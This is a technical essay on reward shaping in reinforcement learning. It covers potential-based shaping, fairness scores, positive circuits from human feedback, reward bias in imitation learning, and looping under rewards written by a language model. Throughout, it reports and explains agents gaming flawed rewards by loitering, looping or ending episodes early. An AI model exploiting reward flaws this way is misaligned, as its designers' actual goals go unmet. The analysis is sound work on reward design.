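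γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s).

The shaping term subtracts the number that the previous step added, even if the potential of s has changed since, so the sum still telescopes and the return changes only by −Φ₀(s₀). The potential doesn't have to converge for this to work, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

The shaping terms no longer cancel if a program uses the newest version of the potential for both states. Suppose the designer raises the potential of Clean from 2 to 4 just after the agent has cleaned the room. Under the correct rule, the agent still loses 2 when it leaves Clean, and Finish still returns 0.9. If the program subtracts the new potential instead, Finish returns 1.8 + 0.9 × (1 − 4) = −0.9, which is worse than leaving the room dirty.

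Stored experience creates more opportunities for this mistake. Many agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one several times. Suppose the potential changes from 2 to 4 and a program rescores only part of the buffer, so that leaving uses the new potential and waiting still uses the old one. Leaving then appears to be worth 1 − 4 = −3, while waiting appears to be worth −0.2 each time, or −2 in total if the agent waits forever. The agent therefore learns to loiter, although it would have learned to leave if either potential had been used throughout.

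The fix is to store the task reward alone and recompute the shaping term each time the agent learns from a transition, using the same version of the potential for every state. The data then all correspond to a single shaped problem. But the agent's existing value estimates still reflect the old potential and take time to adjust. Müller and Kudenko warn that these estimates may be too high or too low for the new potential to guide exploration well.

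Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding that potential to the agent's starting value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence does not extend to potentials that change during learning, since no choice of starting estimates always reproduces the agent's behavior. Starting estimates can include the first version of the potential but not later changes to it.

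For groups of agents, the guarantee is that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the group reaches.

### Potentials that depend on the action

One extension of shaping lets a designer recommend particular actions, not just states, by giving each state-action pair its own potential. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). The terms still telescope, but the value of each action falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them.

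In the room example, suppose the designer recommends leaving by giving it a potential of 0.5 in Clean and every other action a potential of 0. Without shaping, the values of leaving, waiting and spilling are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Shaping changes them to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.81, so an agent that compares them directly would wait. Adding each action's potential back to its shaped value restores the correct order.

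In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice reward into a potential of this kind. The aim was to let an expert reward whatever looked sensible without having to design a potential. Their method learns a potential that satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −(advice reward) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging this equation gives a shaping term equal to the advice reward. The potential starts at zero and changes as the agent learns it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only had to correct for the initial potential, so starting at zero made correction unnecessary.

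Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in this argument. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first step. After that, action values are off by the current potential, which is no longer zero. Without a correction, the advice acts as an ordinary extra reward and can change the best policy.

In a test on a four-cell grid, an expert gave +1 for moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method never learned the shortest path, even with more exploration, but agents that added back the current potential did.

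However, when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The learned potential is the negative of the advice still to come, so good advice lowers it over time. The agent therefore adds back a lower potential than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which biases it against the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues then tried a method that leaves the task reward unchanged. Their agent learns action values from the task reward and separately learns how much advice reward each action leads to. It adds the two together when choosing an action, but the weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, so bad advice can mislead the agent only for a while. This method found the best policy with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice. However, the researchers adjusted how long the advice lasted to suit its quality,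 phasing out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50 in the four-cell grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

### Bonuses that depend on history

Exploration bonuses often depend on what the agent has already seen. For instance, a bonus for unfamiliar states shrinks as the agent revisits them.

One approach is to treat the whole history as the state, so that the original theorem applies. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) does this for language models that use tools, where the history is the full record of actions and results. The paper shows that rewards for intermediate steps are safe if every action that is best under those rewards is also best for the final outcome. Potential-based shaping meets this condition. A score based only on the latest result may not, because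 it can overlook earlier evidence.

Another approach adds the bonus as usual and subtracts it later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that does all the subtracting on the last step of the episode. The method preserves the optimal policies and sped up learning in small grid worlds.

In long episodes, the repayment can become very large because it comes late and the program has to increase it to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a repayment of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

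*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Agents that repaid their bonuses at the end of each episode never scored. Repaying each bonus after a short delay worked better, but those agents still scored less than agents with an ordinary exploration bonus. When the bonus was phased out instead, scores fell as it approached zero and never recovered.

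Their own method keeps the bonus but changes it where it would alter the choice of action. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, the method cuts the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. If an action is at least as good for the task, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the action is not worse overall.

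In the previous section's example, waiting once in Clean loses 0.1 under the task reward. The method therefore leaves a waiting bonus of 0.05 unchanged and cuts a bonus of 0.2 to just under 0.1. Neither resulting bonus is a potential-based shaping term. The necessity half of the theorem doesn't rule out these bonuses, because the agent uses estimates of how good each action is in this particular environment.

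The proof of this guarantee assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that won't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases in the correction gradually. In Montezuma's Revenge, that version beat the ordinary exploration bonus by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs (p = 0.038). All three tested versions beat the earlier methods for preserving the best policy.

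### What a finite learner does

Policy invariance doesn't determine which policy an agent will find with limited training. In Müller and Kudenko's grid worlds, even adding a constant to every nonterminal potential determined whether the agent learned the task.

Adding c to every nonterminal potential changes the reward by −(1 − γ)c on an ordinary step but by −c on the last step. In the same researchers' tests with neural networks, γ was 0.99, so raising each ordinary reward by 1 meant lowering every nonterminal potential by 100, which also raised the reward for the last step by 100.

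Whether that extra reward helps probably depends on whether an early ending means success or failure. In Mountain Car, where this shift gave the best policies, the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the goal. In Cart Pole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart, and the episode ends early if the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Shifts that raised the ordinary rewards left performance near zero there. Shaped agents with no shift or a shift in the other direction learned faster than unshaped agents.

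Khabibullaev and Dandekar observed a similar effect in a grid where the agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap. Touching the lava ends the episode with no task reward. Their potentials were negative and rose towards zero near the goal. Ending the episode in any way removes the negative potential, so the agent earns a positive shaping reward even when it steps into lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

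Dying is never the best policy, because an episode that ends in lava earns the same total shaping reward as one that reaches the goal, and no task reward. But agents have to learn this, and early in training, those with a 7-by-7 view of the grid died in 53% of episodes with this potential, compared with 23% without shaping. With a 5-by-5 view, the rates were 58% and 19%.

The choice of potential also affected how well agents learned. The researchers compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the length of the shortest path around the lava. With the larger view, the average success rate over training was 84% with the shortest-path potential, 56% without shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The shortest path leads through the gap, while a straight line often leads into the lava. With the smaller view, the shortest-path potential again did much better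 than the straight-line potential or no shaping.

The same potential did worse on a map with a wall in place of the lava. With the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents trained with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents learned. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. With a negative potential, the shaping reward on every ordinary step includes a small positive term, −(1 − γ)Φ(s'), which adds up over a long episode.

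Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this caused the loops by adding a constant that turned the small gain into a small loss. Two of 10 agents still failed. The cause remains unknown, but the researchers suggest that agents with a narrow view may struggle to estimate V − Φ, because Φ depends on parts of the map the agents can't see.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) builds the potential from the learner's own value estimates, so it doesn't have to be designed. At each stage of training, the potential of a state is η times the current estimate of its value, where η sets the strength of the shaping. The complication is that a change in the estimates changes the reward, which changes the estimates again.

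They proved that the process converges if the learner stores a separate estimate for each state and action and η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final action values are

Q\*(s, a) − (η/(1 + η))V\*(s),

which preserves the order of actions in each state. But the upper limit is very low. It is about 0.053 in the room and about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. At that limit, the potential settles at only (1 − γ)/2 times V\*, which is 5% of V\* in the room and 0.5% when γ = 0.99. The proof therefore covers only weak shaping when η is positive.

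The experiments used values of η far beyond this range. In a small grid world, the best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates by about 20%. On 40 Atari games, the researchers tried values from 0.5 to 10. With the best value for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6.

These results suggest that strong shaping from the learner's own estimates can help, although the proof doesn't cover this case. The size of the benefit is less certain because the comparison used the best of six settings for each game, with five runs per setting, so some of the apparent gains could be due to chance.

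## Whether a value score is the goal or only guidance

Policy invariance means that a badly chosen potential can't change which policies are optimal under the task reward. For the same reason, a potential can't give the agent a new goal. If a designer cares about cleanliness for its own sake but includes it only as a potential, the agent has no lasting reason to keep the room clean.

### The argument

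1. The value score enters the reward only through the shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
2. Under the theorem's conditions, the shaping term changes every policy's return from a starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).
3. Which policies are optimal depends only on how their returns compare.
4. Therefore, the value score has no effect on which policies are optimal.

Premise 2 is the theorem, and premise 3 follows from the definition of an optimal policy. Premise 1 is the designer's choice, so a designer who dislikes the conclusion has to change premise 1.

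The clearest case is a task reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of −Φ(s₀) and is therefore optimal. In the room, without the reward for leaving, Finish earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Loiter and Churn also earn 0, and so does a policy that leaves the room dirty forever. More generally, two policies that earn the same task reward still earn the same after shaping, even if only one of them keeps the room clean.

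During training, though, an agent can act as if the score were its goal. If the earlier Q-learning agent receives shaping rewards but no task reward, its estimate for cleaning is again 0.9 after it first cleans the room. Its estimate for waiting in Dirty is still 0, so it prefers to clean. As it keeps trying different actions, its estimates for all actions in Clean fall towards −2. Its estimate for cleaning then falls towards 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0, and the preference disappears. A designer who stopped training early could mistake this early preference for a lasting one.

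### A fairness score used both ways

Suppose a program delivers one food parcel a day for two days, each time to one of two households. A delivery to household A earns a task reward of 1. Household B is farther away, so a delivery there earns 0.8. There is no discounting. To score fairness, we can borrow a formula that Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, apply to the wealth of two players in a repeated game:

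1 − 2|x − y|/(x + y),

where x and y are the numbers of parcels the households have received. The score is 1 when the households have received equally many and −1 when one has received everything. Before the first delivery, we set it to 1.

If the score is used as a potential, the shaping reward for the first delivery is −1 − 1 = −2, whichever household gets it. The second delivery ends the episode, where the potential must be 0, so its shaping reward is 0 − (−1) = 1. Shaping therefore lowers every plan's total reward by 1. The designer can instead add the final score to the task reward.

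| Plan | Task reward alone | Score as potential | Final score in the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One parcel each | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Both parcels to B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best plan still gives both parcels to A when the score is used as a potential, but it gives one to each household when the score is part of the task reward. If the designer multiplies the final score by a weight w, the equal split is better when 1.8 + w > 2 − w, or w > 0.1. The designer cannot use shaping to avoid deciding how much task reward fairness is worth.

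A bug could hide the problem. If the program kept the usual potential at the end of the episode, each plan's total shaping reward would be its final score minus 1, and the agent would choose the equal split. The designer might conclude that shaping had made the agent fair, but the agent would stop choosing the equal split once somebody fixed the bug.

The same score can also serve both purposes. A fairness reward that comes only after a hundred deliveries would be sparse. The designer could include the final score in the task reward and also use the current score as a potential, so that the agent gets feedback after each delivery. The potential might speed up learning and would not change how much fairness counts.

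### Judgments and predictions

The fairness score measures how fair the present state is, while a score such as V predicts future task reward. A score of the present state belongs in the task reward if the designer wants the agent to pursue what it measures. A score that predicts task reward is a natural choice of potential, because the task reward already includes what it predicts.

Using V\* as the potential makes the average shaped reward equal to the advantage under optimal play, and the same algebra works for any reference policy π. With Φ = V^π, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is A^π(s, a), which is how much better the action is than following the reference policy. Over a whole trajectory, a policy's expected shaped return is its ordinary expected return minus that of the reference policy.

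The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Suppose it picks at random among the available actions in the room. Its state values are 0.6 in Dirty and about 0.73 in Clean, which give these shaped rewards:

| State | Action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | clean | 0.06 |
| Dirty | wait | −0.06 |
| Clean | leave | 0.27 |
| Clean | wait | −0.07 |
| Clean | spill | −0.19 |

The right action already has the highest immediate reward in both states. Finish has a return of 0.3 from Dirty, its ordinary return of 0.9 minus the random policy's 0.6. But a reference policy can be too poor to help. Loiter never earns task reward, so its values are 0 everywhere and using them as a potential adds nothing.

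Many learning algorithms calculate this kind of shaped reward internally. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes the advantage as the expected temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) estimates advantages by treating the agent's value estimates as a potential and adding up the shaped rewards with a discount factor of γλ instead of γ. Setting λ to 0 keeps only the first shaped reward, and setting it to 1 applies the normal discount. A λ below 1 biases the result if the value estimates are wrong, but not if they are exact, because the later shaped rewards then average zero under the agent's policy.

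Exact values are hard to get. *SUAF* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate advantages, notes that V^π would be the ideal potential for its method but that finding it requires evaluating the policy first. It also shows that only some errors in predicting value affect the comparison of actions, so a potential's usefulness doesn't depend on its accuracy alone. In a continuing task, for instance, an equal error in every state doesn't favor any action over another.

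Errors matter more when a designer replaces the reward with an estimated advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies if the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0. True optimal advantages meet this condition, but estimates may not. Suppose the estimates for Clean are all 0.2 too high. Leaving still has the highest estimate, 0.2, while waiting has 0.1 instead of −0.1. But an agent that receives these estimates as rewards can earn 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 by waiting forever, so it learns to wait instead of leaving.

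*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) trains agents using values that a model has learned to predict from observation alone. It warns that an agent that directly maximizes a faulty prediction can get stuck in a poor region, and it offers γV(s') − V(s) as an alternative reward. This formula contains no task reward, so under the theorem's conditions it would make every policy optimal. The agent would have a lasting preference for the goal only if those conditions were broken, for example by ending the episode at the goal without setting the goal's potential to zero.

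### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they designed rewards. Each had about an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal stops its hunger for one step. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

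Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants tried to guide the agent with other rewards.

Fifty-three percent of participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout, the best policy under the submitted reward kept the agent fed for less time than the best policy for the task. Most of these rewards failed only in harder layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

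The researchers traced many failures to how participants thought about reward. In their spoken comments, 83% ranked the states by how good they were. One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Used as rewards, these numbers make it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever, even though they can seem reasonable as a judgment of the four states. The agent earns 0.3 for every step there, while a trip to the food risks a penalty of 1 for each step it spends hungry and thirsty.

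Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. That reward failed when the food was far away.

The first participant's numbers would be safer if used as a potential. Suppose the task reward is 1 for each step without hunger, and γ = 0.99. A hungry and thirsty agent that drinks gets a one-time shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.3 + 1, or about 1.3. Staying at the water then earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step. The best policy still keeps the agent fed, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends.

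Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfitted their rewards, tuning them too closely to a particular learning setup. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, agents trained with the rejected reward spent about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward. Some of the 15 cases could be due to chance, because the researchers compared each submission with several alternatives under three algorithms. But they counted only differences of more than 20,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

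A larger experiment also suggests that how well a reward function works for training depends heavily on the agent. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The ranking for γ = 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking for γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two reward functions, one that specifies the problem and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first should stay the same when the learner changes, while the second can be retuned. If the second is the first plus a potential-based shaping term, both have the same optimal policies.

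The study covered a single small grid world, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks. But adjusting rewards by trial and error is common. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 22 of 24 practitioners had done it for their most recent reward function.

### Several values at once

A designer who cares about several values can give the agent a separate reward for each. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In the parcel example, let the objectives be the task reward and the final fairness score:

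- Giving both parcels to A has returns of 2 and −1.
- Giving one parcel to each household has returns of 1.8 and 1.
- Giving both parcels to B has returns of 1.6 and −1.

The first two plans are Pareto optimal, but the third is not, because giving both parcels to A earns more task reward and is equally fair.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) extended the shaping theorem to problems with several objectives. If each objective c has its own potential Φ_c, shaping changes every policy's return on that objective by −Φ_c(s₀). The ranking of policies on each objective stays the same, so the same policies are Pareto optimal. In the paper's single-agent experiments, shaping sped up learning and the agents still found the same Pareto optimal policies. When several agents learned together, shaping could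 change which joint policies they learned.

This result helps fairness only if fairness is one of the objectives. If fairness is just a potential for shaping the task reward, the task reward is the single objective, and giving both parcels to A is the only optimal plan.

Many algorithms combine the objectives into one number. With a weighted sum, the shaping terms add up to a single shaping term whose potential is the weighted sum of the potentials, so the theorem still applies. Weighted sums can, however, miss some Pareto optimal policies. If three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no choice of weights makes the (4, 4) policy best.

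Another method multiplies the rewards at each step. Shaping two rewards before multiplying them gives

(R₁ + F₁)(R₂ + F₂) = R₁R₂ + R₁F₂ + R₂F₁ + F₁F₂.

The last three terms generally don't telescope, so the best policy can change. The designer can avoid this by multiplying the task rewards first and adding a shaping term to the product.

Peng, Tian and Fain study agents that maximize the expected value of a nonlinear function of the accumulated rewards. For these agents, even shifting every policy's returns by the same amount can change which policy is best. Suppose the function is the product of two returns. A policy with returns of 4 and 4 scores 16, while one with returns of 9 and 1 scores 9. If shaping lowers every policy's first return by 3, the scores become 1 × 4 = 4 and 6 × 1 = 6, and the order reverses. A potential of zero in every starting state prevents this because it leaves the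 returns unchanged.

### Scores in formal work on value alignment

Researchers who give human values a mathematical form generally treat the score as the goal, but they differ in whether they score actions, states or changes between states. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) gives each value its own reward for each pair of state and action. The alignment of a course of events with a value is the sum of these rewards, optionally discounted. A person's value system is a set of weights on the values, so people can agree about what counts as fair but disagree about how much fairness matters.

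*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) also relates values to actions. Some value judgments about actions, such as that lying is wrong whatever its consequences, can be part of a task reward but not of a potential that depends only on the state.

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) scores changes in state instead. It models a value as a preference between pairs of states, expressed as a number from −1 to 1, and uses these preferences to evaluate norms, which are rules that govern behavior. A norm's alignment with a value is the average preference over all the transitions that can occur under that norm. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) similarly judges a norm by whether it leads to more preferred states.

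In one of Sierra and colleagues' examples, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 9. One measure of equality scores each round by how much it reduces the gap between the players' total earnings, where the gap is measured as a share of the larger total. This is a raw difference reward, so the scores telescope, and a game's average score depends only on its length and on the gaps at the start and end.

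That explains two of their results. When one player always made the same choice, a flat tax of one third was no better aligned with equality than no tax, because it reduces both totals by the same proportion. A progressive tax did better. It takes nothing from earnings of 0 or 3, 3 from earnings of 6, and 5 from earnings of 9. If one player always cooperates and the other does so in five of ten rounds, the totals without tax are 30 and 75, a gap of 60%. With the progressive tax they are 15 and 35, a gap of about 57%.

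Montes and Sierra (2020) use the same model but score equality by the state reached, which is a level reward. They note that a formula based on the change in inequality is also possible. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), they score only the final state and mention the average or minimum over all visited states as alternatives.

These choices can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two ten-round games both start with an equality score of 1. In the first, the score is −1 for nine rounds and returns to 1 in the last. In the second, it stays at 1 for nine rounds and ends at 0.5. The second game ranks much higher by average level, 0.95 against −0.8. The first ranks higher by average change, 0 against −0.05, even though its players were unequal for nine of the ten rounds.

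## Rewarding time in high-scoring states

A level reward gives the agent the score of the state it reaches at each step. Unlike the shaping term, it doesn't subtract the previous state's score, so an agent that stays in a good state receives that state's score at every step.

The total therefore depends on how long the agent spends in each state. Let d(x) be the discounted time in state x, counting 1 if the agent is in x after the first step, γ if it is there after the second, γ² after the third, and so on. Over a whole trajectory, the level rewards add up to the sum of Φ(x)d(x) over all states.

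In the room, only Clean has a score above zero, so the level reward pays for time in Clean:

| Policy | Discounted time in Clean | Level reward | Task reward | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Loiter | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Churn | 5.26 | 10.53 | 0 | 10.53 |

The best policy is now to clean the room and wait there forever. Churn also beats Finish, but it can't beat Loiter because steps spent in Dirty earn nothing. The problem with the level reward is therefore the strong incentive to stay, not any incentive to make a mess.

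### The finishing condition

Suppose the agent is in Clean and receives a final payment P for leaving. If it waits forever instead, it earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. It should leave only if P is more than 20, and the task reward is only 1. In general, finishing from a state with score Φ requires

P > Φ/(1 − γ).

Comparing leaving now with leaving one step later gives the same condition. Waiting one step and then leaving earns Φ + γP, which is less than P only when P exceeds Φ/(1 − γ).

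The required reward for leaving grows quickly as γ approaches 1, from 200 at γ = 0.99 to 2,000 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting or a time limit, no finite reward is enough. A longer route out also raises the requirement. With γ = 0.9, if the agent had to walk through nine states with a score of 0 before leaving on the tenth step, the reward would have to exceed 20/0.9⁹, or about 52.

The designer could instead reduce the score. If the final reward stays at 1, the agent leaves when the score of Clean is below 0.1.

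### Positive and negative rewards

The threshold of 20 also depends on where the designer sets the zero point. Scores of −2 for Dirty and 0 for Clean keep the two states in the same order, but waiting in Clean now gives no reward, so any positive final reward is enough.

The zero point matters because an agent receives a reward of 0 after an episode ends. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent has a reason to delay the ending, and if every step gives a negative reward, it has a reason to hurry. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a continuing task because the task never ends.

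Negative rewards can cause the opposite failure when there is an easy way out. Give the room a second exit, through which the agent can leave from Dirty without any task reward, and call this policy Quit. Then subtract a constant c from the scores of Dirty and Clean, leaving Done at 0:

| c | Return of Finish | Return of Loiter | Return of Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | −5 | 0 |
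| 4 | −1.1 | −20 | 0 |

Finish is the best policy only when c is between 1.9 and 2.9. The agent loiters if c is lower, and leaves while the room is still dirty if c is higher.

### Human trainers and rewarding loops

People who train agents by hand tend to give more reward than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined feedback from 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive the car in Mountain Car. Forty-five of them gave more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines per game.

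This feedback can act like a level reward with mostly positive scores. If an agent earns an average of 0.5 per step in a loop of states and γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever gives a discounted return of 50. That may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

To test the effect, the researchers modeled the feedback of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used the models to reward new agents for 4,000 episodes. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models with γ = 1, and all of them repeated a circuit. However, the original trainers had taught agents that considered only the next reward (γ = 0), and may have adapted their feedback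 to those agents.

A second experiment removed this mismatch. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an agent with one of five discount factors between 0 and 1, and that agent learned from the participant's feedback as they gave it.

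Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. Those with γ = 0 were much more likely than those with γ = 1 to reach the water all five times (p = 0.0006), although the groups had only 10 and 7 participants. The agents planned almost perfectly for the feedback they received, so poor planning is unlikely to explain the decline. In 35 of the 42 sessions (83%), the trainer's feedback contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created one.

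Knox and Stone first suggested that agents should consider only immediate human reward. But the trainer then has to teach the right action everywhere, because the agent can't learn to pursue a distant goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they instead tried a continuing task, in which reaching the water sent the agent back to the start, where it could keep earning reward.

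Agents with γ = 0.99 now succeeded about as often as short-sighted ones, and they seemed to have learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 still reached the water, while none of those with γ below 0.9 did.

The repair worked less well with agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby states, as many practical algorithms do. These agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that updated the whole grid. Knox and Stone suspect that positive feedback made familiar states look better than unvisited ones, whose estimates were still 0.

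Booth and colleagues connect these findings to the similar habits of the specialists in their own study.

### Reward bias in imitation learning

A similar problem arose in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the reward is usually 0 after the episode ends.

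*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. The experiment trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The discriminator was untrained and gave D = 0.5 for everything, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, because it earned more reward by staying upright longer, which is a large part of the task in Hopper.

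The same positive formula failed in two tasks that the agent had to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in one task and push one block next to another in the second. People had recorded 600 demonstrations using virtual reality equipment, but when the agent received no reward after the episode ended, it completely failed to learn the expert's behavior.

A small example explains the failure. The expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A looping agent returns from the second state to the first once before going to the goal. Suppose the discriminator gives almost no reward for going back, since the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more than the loop only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. Kostrikov and colleagues calculated that an ideal discriminator's reward for the first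 step would be about 63% of its reward for the last.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a more general condition. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of r for every expert action and 0 for every other action. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn r, or it can take a non-expert action and then alternate between expert and non-expert actions, earning r on every second step. Alternating is worth γr/(1 − γ²), which is more than r when γ is above about 0.618. Most applications use a much higher γ.

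Kostrikov and colleagues treated the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, which the agent keeps receiving. The discriminator can then learn that experts reach the end and reward the agent for being there. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks. Giving the agent all of this future reward in a single step, as γr/(1 − γ) for a reward of r per step, should have the same effect in theory but was much less stable in practice.

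Jena and colleagues found that, with this solution, the learned reward may not distinguish success from failure if all endings lead to the same final state. They tested this in grid worlds where, for example, opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. Both their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method and the always-negative formula converged to poor policies.

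They proposed log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. With a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor ending the episode early gives more reward than following the expert. This formula did better in their tests with several endings, although they averaged only three runs per method. But real discriminators aren't perfect, and Kostrikov and colleagues had observed that the same formula tends to give negative rewards early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert, so agents often learned to end the episode early.

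*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small environments that test for this problem. They have the same states and actions, but every step earns 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The agent can move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early, so the right behavior depends entirely on the sign of the reward.

The documentation for imitation, a software library for these methods, goes further and recommends fixed-length episodes for evaluation. It explains that an algorithm can solve the usual versions of Mountain Car and Cart Pole by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative, so good scores on these tasks are weak evidence that it learned the expert's goals. By default, the library therefore blocks the affected methods from training on episodes of varying length. Its developers argue that the fix by Kostrikov and colleagues removes the bias towards one sign but still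 lets algorithms exploit information from when episodes end.

### Repeated bonuses in rewards written by language models

Even a small level reward can cause loitering. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a reward function that a language model wrote for a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The function gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

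The experiments used γ = 0.99, so an endless series of forward steps would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. The bonus can therefore outweigh a final reward of 1 if episodes are long enough. Adding up positive scores for each step of a language model's reasoning can similarly favor longer answers.

The researchers call this failure reward flooding. To detect it, they trained agents for 500 episodes and looked for an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. They then gave the language model its code, the results and any warnings, and asked for a revision. Average success on the key-and-door task rose from 58% with the first version of the reward to 98% after up to three revisions.

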